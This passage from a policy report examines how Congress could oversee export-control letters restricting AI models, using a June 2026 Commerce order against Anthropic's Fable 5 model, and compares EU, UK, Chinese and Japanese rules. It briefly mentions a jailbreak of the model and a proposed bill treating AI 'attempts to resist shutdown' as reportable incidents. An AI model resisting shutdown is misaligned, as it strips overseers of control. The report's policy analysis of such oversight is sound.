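| Report on emerging technology | Eight committees | At least every 180 days | Yes, if the letter relies on section 4817 |
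| Report under the 2025 transparency act | House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees | Yearly, starting by 19 August 2026 | No |

Section 4821(c), printed in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement*, requires the President to give the two committees the "intent and rationale" of any proposed change to the regulations. If BIS had written a rule for every model with Fable 5's abilities, the committees would have received an explanation before it took effect. A letter to one company does not change the regulations, so this section did not require Lutnick to explain his order to the committees, even though the order applied worldwide.

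The annual report due at the end of December 2026 covers the fiscal year that ended in September, which includes the June order. Section 4824 of the U.S. Code requires Commerce to review how its controls have addressed threats to national security and affected American scientific leadership, and to describe its work on emerging technologies. But Commerce doesn't have to list its letters, and it could cover the Anthropic episode in a sentence.

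The 180-day report fits best because section 4817(e), in FindLaw's copy, requires Commerce to report on the results of actions it takes under the emerging-technology provision, including notices to a single company. Lutnick's letter was the first use of that power, according to an export-control expert cited by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The reporting duty was still in the law in April 2026, according to a copy of the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*. Because no more than 180 days may pass between reports, the committees should receive one that covers the letter by 9 December 2026.

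Commerce must coordinate that report with the Defense and State departments, whose agreement Kessler said it did not need for the letter itself. Those departments will therefore have a formal chance to comment on the order about six months after Lutnick signed it. But Congress asked only for "results", so Commerce could leave out its evidence and report only that it imposed a control, reached an agreement and withdrew the control. It also doesn't have to publish the report.

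Commerce could avoid the reporting duty next time by relying only on the military-intelligence rule, which has no reporting requirement of its own. It can't easily avoid it for the June letter, because saying now that the letter was not an action under section 4817 would mean giving up one of the letter's two legal grounds.

The newest reporting duty comes from the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), which requires Commerce to give Congress an annual report on licence applications, other requests for authorisation and checks on how buyers use what they receive. The report covers only buyers that are in a country under a US arms embargo and are also on the Entity List or a similar list of military end users. For each application, Commerce must name the applicant, the item, the buyer, the estimated value and the decision. An is-informed letter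 is not an application, so the act does not require Commerce to report it. Even if Anthropic had applied for a licence to serve the hospital in Toronto, the act would not have covered the application, because Canada is not under a US arms embargo.

Some members of Congress can also demand information. Under section 4820(h), Commerce must give a committee with jurisdiction any information "obtained" under ECRA or the EAR if the committee's chair or ranking minority member (the senior member from the other party) asks for it. None of the nine signatories wrote in either role, and neither letter cites this power. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, used it on 23 July. She demanded documents about a gap in the chip controls, which she says Commerce created when it stopped enforcing the Biden-era framework (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power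 Under Statute*, 2026).

A similar demand might not produce the evidence behind the June order. Section 4820(h) clearly covers licence applications and reports from exporters. But Amazon raised its finding with the White House in a phone call, and CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, so Commerce could argue that it obtained neither the finding nor the test results under the export rules.

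### From delegated power to a duty to report

The senators don't spell out their reasoning, but their claim seems to rest on this argument:

1. Congress holds the power over exports, and officials exercise it on Congress's behalf.
2. Congress can supervise them only if it knows what they did and why.
3. Private letters keep that information from Congress.
4. Officials should therefore report to Congress when they restrict a model by letter.

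The Constitution clearly supports the claim that the executive's power over exports is delegated by Congress. In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Khawam (2026) counts four comprehensive statutes on dual-use exports since 1949, each of which changed the conditions on which the executive holds that power. Lutnick could not have threatened Anthropic with ECRA's penalties if Congress had not passed the act.

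But delegating power doesn't automatically create a duty to report everything. A company's board can ask its manager for monthly accounts or only an annual summary. Congress chose to require annual and 180-day reports, and keeping it "fully apprised" would go well beyond either.

Congress needs information to decide whether those choices still make sense. When members considered Kessler's request to more than double BIS's enforcement budget at the July hearing, Representative Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should instead scrutinise the agency's policies. Members can't do that without knowing what standard BIS applies. To judge the June order, a committee would need to know the legal authority for it, the ability or user that caused concern, the outline of the evidence, the names of the officials responsible and the conditions for lifting it. It would not need the text of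 the jailbreak or the name of an intelligence source.

Private letters can, but need not, keep information from Congress. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that major policies increasingly take the form of letters to individual companies. But nothing in section 4820 authorises Commerce to withhold information from Congress, and Lutnick could have sent the committees a copy of his letter that day.

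Members instead learned about the order from Anthropic's announcement and from reporters, who had seen the letter by 15 June. Anthropic could hardly have hidden the shutdown of a product with so many users. If the letter had concerned a model not yet used outside the company, the public might never have heard of it. A developer that wanted to stay on good terms with the government might also have kept quiet.

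The argument therefore gives Congress a good reason to require prompt reports on such letters, but it doesn't show that officials broke a duty in June. The senators seem to accept this, since they describe their requests as interim measures and want Congress to pass a statutory framework.

### Objections to reporting

The need for speed is a strong objection to requiring advance notice, since an urgent order can't wait for a committee to read it, but it is a weak objection to requiring a report afterward. A later report wouldn't delay the order, and writing a short account within a few days shouldn't be hard. If Commerce can't explain an order by then, it probably had no settled reason for issuing it.

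A report might expose an intelligence source or explain how to get past a model's filters. Officials can put such details in a classified annex, as the senators suggested, and the committees that receive the 180-day report already include both intelligence committees. But developers who want to know whether their own models are at risk still need an unclassified statement of the standard.

**Business confidentiality.** Anthropic might not want its test results or customer lists in a committee's files. ECRA already forbids members to disclose what a company submitted in confidence, unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. A law on chemical weapons, the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information*, similarly gives committees companies' secrets on request but restricts further disclosure. In an earlier letter, held at the Ford Library, an official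 offers a House subcommittee the confidential export reports it had requested if it gives adequate written assurances. They disagreed about the terms of access, a much smaller dispute than whether Congress may see the reports at all.

Every additional reader makes a leak more likely, whatever the rules. Suppose each office that receives a report has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it. If the report goes to the chair and ranking member of two committees, the chance of at least one leak is about 4 per cent. With eight committees, it is about 15 per cent. It therefore makes sense to send the most sensitive details to a few people and a summary to the rest. Even so, the June letter reached reporters within three days.

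**Presidential authority.** David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a social-media post that called a bill on chip exports an assault on the President's authority. Khawam answers that the President's power over these exports comes from statutes, and that Congress has imposed conditions on arms sales for 50 years. The President has a better claim to keep internal advice and diplomatic messages private. Congress would therefore have a stronger case for requiring a statement of reasons than for demanding every memo.

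Congress once required more of the executive than it does now. Under a 1977 statute archived by the U.S. House, when buyers could also get goods from abroad, the President could keep national-security controls on them only if he had adequate evidence that removing the controls would harm national security. He also had to describe the nature of that evidence in a semiannual report. Under a rule like this, Commerce would have had to respond to Anthropic's claim that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable 5.

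Reporting a restriction to Congress after imposing it does not end the restriction. Lutnick imposed his "until further notice", so it would have bound Anthropic indefinitely if he had done nothing. An expiry date makes officials decide again whether to keep a restriction. Congress has used this approach before. The former Export Administration Act, in the U.S. Code (1994), required the President to weigh the cost to American companies against the benefit to policy when he considered extending older foreign-policy controls. A 30-day limit would not have affected the June controls, which lasted 18 days, but a 14-day limit would have required a decision by 26 June, when Lutnick was still keeping Fable 5 off the market.

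### Four ways to bind the executive

Congress could require the executive to give notice before a decision, report on it afterwards, allow Congress a chance to block it, or follow a fair procedure for the company. It could also combine these requirements.

| Design | Example | Effect on an order like the one of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Report afterwards | The 180-day report on emerging technology | Takes effect at once, and Congress learns the reasons later |
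| Notify first | The 1998 rule on computer thresholds | Has to wait, unless there is an emergency exception |
| Veto by joint resolution | Arms sales and the AI OVERWATCH Act | Congress can stop it, but usually needs two-thirds of both chambers |
| Set procedures | The senators' list and the FRONTIER Act draft | The company learns the reasons, can reply and can appeal |

Reports are most useful when Congress can still act on them. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers of the most capable models to tell Commerce about dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it, according to the Gladewater Mirror. For the gravest incidents, Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours. Reportable incidents would include the theft of model weights, attempts to resist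 shutdown and abilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure.

As the newspaper describes it, the bill covers the actions of models and intruders. It would not require Commerce to report its own restrictions, so Congress might have heard about the jailbreak but not about Lutnick's response. The same 48-hour deadline would also work for is-informed letters. Congressional leaders would then have had an account of the June order by 14 June, the day before Anthropic's staff met Commerce officials.

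Congress has required advance notice mainly when officials wanted to relax a control. Under the defence act for fiscal year 1998, exporters had to notify the government before selling computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia. The President could raise that threshold only 180 days after sending Congress a report justifying the change. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. Computer makers lost some sales because of the delay, but it didn't create a security risk.

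If Congress applied the same rule to new restrictions, attackers could use a dangerous model while officials waited. Even the notice period for relaxing a threshold would have to be much shorter for AI. A Chinese open-weight model took about five months to match Mythos Preview at building cyber-attacks, so a 180-day wait could outlast the lead the control was protecting.

The executive must notify Congress 30 days before it approves a major arms sale, or 15 days for NATO members and some other allies. Congress can also stop the sale by passing a joint resolution of disapproval, which the President can veto like any other bill. Congress once claimed the power to block a sale by a vote that the President couldn't veto. In INS v. Chadha (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court held that one chamber can't overturn an executive decision on its own, because a measure that changes someone's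 legal position must pass both chambers and be presented to the President. Congress rewrote the arms-sales law to comply.

As a result, legislators usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale that the President wants. Khawam reports that members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval and that none has blocked a sale. He finds that Congress has more influence before the formal notice. The State Department shows committee staff a planned sale 20 to 40 days in advance, and generally holds back the notice if a chair or ranking member objects. But the committees can't enforce these holds, and in February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite one.

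The AI OVERWATCH Act would apply the arms-sales model to advanced AI chips. Commerce would have to notify the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees 30 days before licensing certain chips for China, Russia and other countries of concern, or 60 days during the summer recess. Congress could block the licence by joint resolution. Commerce would have to refuse every application for chips more powerful than Nvidia's H200, with no emergency waiver. Khawam considers the lack of a waiver defensible because it is hard to imagine an emergency that would require sending such chips to an adversary. He is more worried that the informal consultation won't develop when the administration opposes the bill's purpose.

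A veto would have been almost no use against the June order, which ended before a 30-day window would have closed. The same window would have kept Fable 5 unavailable until 30 July after Lutnick's third letter, while Congress decided whether to object. A waiting period suits irreversible decisions, such as a licence to send a model's weights to a company in an arms-embargoed country. It is less necessary for a hosted model, because the provider can cut off access later.

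Set procedures are the only one of these designs aimed mainly at protecting the company. The senators' list includes notice, a chance to present technical evidence, protection of business secrets, deadlines, standards for emergencies, a way to fix the problem and a route to reconsideration or appeal. None of this has to delay an urgent order. Suppose Congress let Commerce restrict a model immediately but required it to:

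- give the developer unclassified reasons within 3 days;
- allow 7 days for a reply;
- confirm, narrow or withdraw the order within 14 days of issuing it.

Under this procedure, Anthropic would have had the reasons by 15 June, and its reply would have been due by 22 June. Lutnick would have had to decide by 26 June, the day he actually released Mythos 5 to some organisations. The procedure would therefore not have delayed the government.

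It would also have created a dated record that could settle some of the disagreements about June. For example, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, while officials complained afterwards that the company had not taken their concerns seriously. Both could be true if the approval came before Amazon's finding, but the public accounts don't show who approved what.

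Commerce might miss its deadlines. Because ECRA exempts Commerce's work from most ordinary court review, a developer would have trouble forcing it to issue an overdue decision. Congress could solve this by giving a court power to enforce the deadlines, or by making a restriction lapse if Commerce doesn't confirm it in time. A lapse is simpler, but it would be dangerous if officials missed a deadline on a model that was helping attackers. Congress could allow one short extension if the Secretary personally certifies the need for it.

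The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, would require Commerce to give notice and hold a hearing before compelling an AI developer to correct a problem it had left unsolved. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes the outline that Trahan published on 19 November. Independent assessors would work on site at companies that develop the most powerful models and had spent at least $5 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. The assessors would have access to the companies' internal models and staff, and could recommend fixes.

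Before such a hearing, the developer would have seen the assessor's findings and had a chance to respond, which Anthropic says it didn't get in June. But the outline is about safety in general, and if the final bill leaves BIS's export powers as they are, Commerce could still skip the hearing by sending an is-informed letter.

The best combination for a restriction on a hosted model is probably a report to Congress within 48 hours, a quick procedure for the company and an expiry date. Together, these would have given Congress and Anthropic most of what they lacked in June without stopping Lutnick from acting that day. Advance notice and a possible veto make more sense for licences to export weights to adversaries. Rules that apply only to formal orders would miss the informal requests that the senators asked about, unless Congress also required officials to record and report those.

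### Where the bills stood in December 2026

By early December Congress had enacted none of these bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act had gone furthest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January, and its supporters now hoped to attach a revised text to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions.

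The defence bill was behind schedule. The House narrowly passed its version on 22 July, as Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* reported. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Kasanmascheff found that, as of 23 November, a proposed Senate amendment contained a ban on some of the most powerful chips, but the House text contained nothing comparable. The House version includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, but only within the Defense Department. None of the provisions described in these reports would require Commerce to tell Congress about a letter to an AI developer.

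Trahan was still revising the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Moran had introduced his incident-reporting bill and was about to co-chair a new House AI safety caucus of more than two dozen members. Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. As committee chairs, they will be able to call hearings and issue subpoenas, which they couldn't do on their own in the minority. Access to records can improve oversight. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican chair, Brian Mast, released licensing records showing that by May Commerce had approved almost 880,000 American AI chips for Chinese buyers.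 Lau and colleagues list chip exports and AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the Democrats' planned oversight subjects, but do not mention the June order.

Senators were also arguing over who should handle AI. John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee and Chris Van Hollen proposed a joint panel with the House, while some incoming chairs worried that a new body would interfere with their work. The choice affects who can demand export-control documents, because section 4820(h) gives that right only to committees with the appropriate jurisdiction.

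Democrats will find it harder to impose new reporting duties than to obtain documents. They will be four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate on most Senate bills. If President Trump vetoes a bill and every member votes, they will need about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override him.

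## How do other governments divide these decisions?

The European Union, the United Kingdom, China and Japan all have laws they could use to restrict exports of a frontier model. None appears to have used those laws to restrict a model, its weights or access to it.

| | EU | United Kingdom | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal test of risk | International commitments, security policy, end use and diversion | Harmful consequences listed in the 2002 act, plus published licensing criteria | Danger to national security and interests, or breach of international obligations | Harm to international peace and security |
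| Who decides | The Commission amends the common list and national authorities issue licences | The trade department, advised by the foreign and defence ministries | The commerce ministry, with State Council approval for temporary controls | The Cabinet sets the list and the economy ministry issues licences |
| Can a letter catch an unlisted item? | Yes, for certain weapons, military and surveillance uses | Yes, for certain weapons and military uses | Yes, for any danger to national security and interests | Yes, for weapons uses |
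| What the legislature is told | It can block list changes and gets a public annual report | It can annul orders, gets an annual report and questions ministers | The Export Control Law requires no report | It has no vote on the list, but must approve some emergency measures |

All four governments can require a licence for an unlisted item by writing to the exporter, so Lutnick's method was not unique to the United States. They differ in which dangers justify a letter and in who else learns of the decision.

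### The EU's common list

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) puts the European Commission in charge of the list of controlled items and leaves licensing to the member states. A French developer would apply in Paris for a licence that is valid throughout the EU. If it wanted to send model weights from a server in Finland to a company in India, French officials would first have to consult Finland and could not grant the licence if Finland objected.

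Article 15 of the regulation, as reproduced in Respectus' *EU* (2024), requires national officials to take account of "all relevant considerations", including the intended end use and the risk of diversion. Like the American tests, it sets no numerical threshold.

The Commission amends the list by delegated act, a regulation it adopts using powers given to it by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either body can block an act within two months, or four if it asks for more time, but neither can rewrite it. They can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. Congress has weaker control over the American list because the President can veto its objections.

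Neither body has stopped an update. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists seven delegated acts adopted by December 2025, all of which took effect. Parltrack's *List of dual-use items* records that Parliament allowed one of these acts to proceed on 5 January 2022, eleven weeks after the Commission adopted it.

The same report shows that a reporting duty can fail when the report comes too late. The Commission's power ran for five years from 9 September 2021 and would renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objected at least three months before the term ended. To inform that choice, the Commission had to report nine months before the end of the term, in December 2025. Its report is dated 24 July 2026, about six weeks after the deadline for objecting.

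The Commission may change the list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in international export control groups or treaties. When those groups reached an impasse over new technologies, member states accepted commitments among themselves, and the Commission treated these as commitments made as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main group for dual-use goods. Covington's *The EU's strategic use of sanctions and export controls in 2026* (2026) points out that the arrangement had not put the items on its own lists. Someone could argue in court that the Commission's approach goes beyond what the regulation allows.

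The Commission has used this route twice. According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the 2025 update added quantum computers and very fast chips, and the update of 20 November 2026 added less powerful data-centre chips and more chipmaking equipment. The article's detailed account of the new entries mentions no AI models or model weights.

The route is slow for AI. Member states confirmed the first set of commitments on 23 May 2025, and the entries took effect almost six months later, on 15 November. The second set took just over seven months. By comparison, a Chinese open-weight model took about five months to match Mythos Preview at building cyber-attacks. The regulation has an urgent procedure for removing a country from the EU's general licences, but not for adding an item to the control list.

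A listing would at least have been less restrictive for allies than Lutnick's letter was. One general licence covers eligible exports to Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and a few other countries, so the hospital in Toronto might have kept its copy of a listed model without anyone applying for a licence.

### How one member state could act

Suppose the French developer's model finds software flaws as well as Mythos does, and French officials don't want to wait for the common list. They can require a licence by informing the developer that the model may contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or to certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. But the regulation, much like the American rule, limits those military uses to making or maintaining weapons and other listed military items, so this power would probably not cover cyber-attacks. A separate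 rule on surveillance covers only items "specially designed" for watching people covertly, which a general-purpose model is not.

Article 9 would serve them better because it lets a member state restrict any unlisted dual-use item for reasons of public security or human rights. France would have to tell the Commission and the other member states without delay, giving "the precise reasons", and the Commission would have to publish the measure. France could act about as fast as Lutnick, but it couldn't lawfully tell only the company about the measure.

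If France put the restriction on a national control list, the other member states could rely on it too. German officials, for example, could notify a German developer of a similar model that it needs a licence if they thought the model might be used in ways that threaten public security. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) describes the lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland in the July 2026 compilation, which cover chips, chipmaking equipment, quantum computers and surveillance systems. Governments therefore use Article 9, but for hardware and conventional software.

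Legislators learn about licensing decisions much later. The European Commission must publish an annual report on the number, value and destination of exports that member states authorised, and on refusals. Its *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) announced the 2024 figures, a total of €77.6 billion, in June 2026. At that pace, a licence refusal from June 2026 would be reported in mid-2028, as part of a total.

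National parliaments may see more of the list itself. The Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026) records that the parliament received a restricted draft on 26 January, a day before officials met in Brussels to discuss it, and a revised draft in April. Exporters could not read the final text until months later.

Since June, EU officials have talked about AI models mainly as something Europe might lose access to. A Commission spokesman, quoted in Mediafax's *SUA limitează accesul străinilor la AI avansată*, said that measures like the US limits on foreigners' access to advanced AI should not discriminate against partners and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Neither proposed an export control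 on European models.

### The United Kingdom

The UK Parliament passed the Export Control Act 2002 after an inquiry into arms sales to Iraq criticised ministers for relying on a 1939 wartime law that gave Parliament little oversight. Under the 2002 act, ministers impose controls by order and must lay each order before Parliament. Either House can annul an order, normally within 40 days, but it can take effect in the meantime. The House of Commons last used this kind of power, on any subject, in 1979.

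The act also limits ministers to controlling goods and technology whose export or use could have certain consequences, including harm to national security, regional instability, breaches of human rights, terrorism and serious crime. "Serious crime" would include a gang that extorts money from hospitals, which the American military-intelligence rule does not cover.

The UK government can restrict an unlisted item by letter, but only on narrower grounds than the Export Control Act allows. The Export Control Joint Unit, which handles licences, can inform an exporter that the item needs a licence because it may help to make weapons of mass destruction, or because it may serve certain military purposes in embargoed countries and a few others, including China. Ministers would probably need a new order to restrict a model because criminals might use it, and Parliament and competitors could read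 that order.

Ministers must report to Parliament on export controls each year, and the government publishes licensing statistics every quarter. Until 2024, members of four select committees examined arms exports together. The Business and Trade Committee now leads that work. It can question ministers and publish its criticisms, but it can't stop a licence.

British courts have more power to review export decisions than American courts have under ECRA. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully in licensing arms for Saudi Arabia, because they had not assessed whether past air strikes in Yemen broke humanitarian law. The government had to retake the decisions, and it resumed licensing the following year. A developer challenging a British letter could similarly argue that officials had skipped a necessary step in assessing the risk.

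In April 2024 the government also put quantum computers and some advanced chip technology on its own control list without international agreement. It has not listed AI models, although its AI Security Institute probably knows more about their dangerous capabilities than any other public body in Europe. Like CAISI, the institute can test models but has no power to license them.

### China

China has two sets of rules that could apply to a model. One of them, the Export Control Law of 2020, covers dual-use goods, technologies and services. It lets the commerce ministry require a licence for an unlisted item by informing the exporter that the item may endanger national security and interests. None of the other three governments can impose a licence requirement by letter on such broad grounds.

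With the State Council's approval, the ministry can also impose a temporary control on an unlisted item for up to two years. It must announce the control publicly, and review it before it expires. In 2023 it used this power on some civilian drones. In this respect, Chinese law restricts officials more than American law restricted Lutnick, whose letter had no end date.

An older system, under China's foreign trade rules, prohibits or restricts the export of technologies listed in a catalogue. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the Chinese government added two entries that apply to algorithms. One covers technology that recommends content to users by analysing data about them. The other covers technology for interacting with AI, such as speech recognition.

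The entry on recommendations gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok's algorithm, and in September 2025 Chinese officials said they would review the export of TikTok's technology as part of a deal. The commerce ministry doesn't seem to have applied the entry on interaction to a frontier model, though an official could argue that it covers a chatbot's ability to understand requests.

Beijing uses the Export Control Law against specific foreign organisations. On 24 July 2026 the ministry banned exports of dual-use items to 14 publicly named European organisations, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall and a Polish technical university. It also ordered exporters to stop shipments already under way and forbade people abroad to pass on Chinese items. The news report *China amplia restrições a entidades da UE e expande controle de exportação* (2026) says that the ministry cited national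 security but gave no specific reasons for choosing the 14. Nobody outside the government could therefore check the case against them.

The Export Control Law doesn't require the ministry to report its controls to the National People's Congress. The State Council files its regulations with the congress's standing committee, but the ministry doesn't file its individual decisions there.

Beijing has so far let Chinese developers publish model weights, including those of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Woodward and Rogoyski report that analysts think this could change, for example if someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. Any control imposed then would affect only later models.

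### Japan

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires a licence to export goods or provide technology that the Cabinet has specified as a possible threat to international peace and security. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry issues the licences and can notify an exporter that an unlisted item also needs one because it might contribute to weapons. Japan's parliament, the Diet, does not vote on the list or the notifications.

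Japan's Diet does vote on one kind of restriction. If the Cabinet decides that Japan's own peace and security require special trade measures, it can impose them at once, but it must seek the Diet's approval within 20 days, or promptly in the next session if the Diet isn't sitting. If the Diet refuses, the government must end the measures. The Diet has approved bans on trade with North Korea in this way.

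Under such a rule, Lutnick could have sent his letter on 12 June but would have had to justify it to Congress by 2 July. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, so Congress might never have voted, but officials would have had to prepare a public case while the order was in force. One large gap in the rule is that it would not require the Japanese government to use the special procedure for an AI model if an ordinary letter would be enough.

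### Why a shared entry is hard to agree

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their restrictions through a committee called CoCom, whose members could veto one another's sales to the Soviet bloc. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members and no such veto. Members agree on common lists, and each government then decides what to license.

Members can still veto changes to the lists, because every change needs consensus. Russia is a member, and according to Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, it has consistently vetoed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Members do still agree on some changes. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* notes that the EU's 2025 update included changes agreed there in 2024. Many of the changes that the 2026 update adopted from export-control regimes relaxed old limits on things like industrial lasers and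 batteries, so members can apparently still agree to loosen controls. The arrangement keeps its discussions confidential, so outsiders can't check which members blocked which changes.

Adding AI models to the control lists would be difficult even without Russia. Under the arrangement's criteria, members deciding whether to list a dual-use item should consider whether it is available from countries outside the group, whether they can control its export effectively, and whether they can specify it clearly and objectively. A frontier model does badly on all three. China, the main source of capable open-weight models, is not a member. Published weights cannot be recalled, and the common lists exempt software in the public domain. Neither training compute nor test scores would give members a specification that is both clear and reliable.

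In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control something similar, software that creates or directs "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade a computer's defences to steal data or take control. Security researchers objected that they might have to apply for licences to share attack code across borders, which they do to fix flaws. In 2017 the members added exemptions for people who disclose flaws or respond to attacks. The United States did not put the entry into its own rules until 2021.

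That entry is still on the common lists, and it is probably the closest they come to covering an AI model. It covers only software "specially designed or modified" for the purpose. A company that retrained a model solely to write attacks might need a licence to export it. The entry would almost certainly not cover Fable 5, which people also used for legal drafting.

The most likely shared control is therefore one that a smaller group of countries adopts separately, as EU members did for chips. The group would have to include the United States for the control to matter for hosted models. After the June shutdown, European governments might ask for guaranteed access in return.

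### Hosted access under the four laws

No court in these jurisdictions appears to have decided whether a foreign subscriber's use of an AI model is an export. EU law gives officials a somewhat stronger case than American law does for saying that it is. The EU definition of an export includes "making available in an electronic form" software or technology to people outside the EU, so officials need not show that anything moved. British law inherited similar wording. A developer could still object, as in the United States, that a subscriber never receives the software.

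European officials could regulate the model's replies instead. EU law separately controls technical assistance, which includes passing on "working knowledge or skills" by electronic means. If French officials told a provider that an account in Iran was using its model to get help with a listed missile part, the provider might need authorisation to continue. This would target the danger more precisely than a control on the whole model, and it would not affect the hospital in Toronto. But officials can use this power only if they know about the account, and it covers only help related to listed items, not finding flaws in ordinary software.

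Japan regulates transactions that provide technology, which leaves open whether a subscription to an AI model is covered. The Chinese law is the clearest because it explicitly covers services, so Beijing would not have to argue that a subscription is a shipment. This wording would help Beijing only with models that Chinese developers keep on their own servers.
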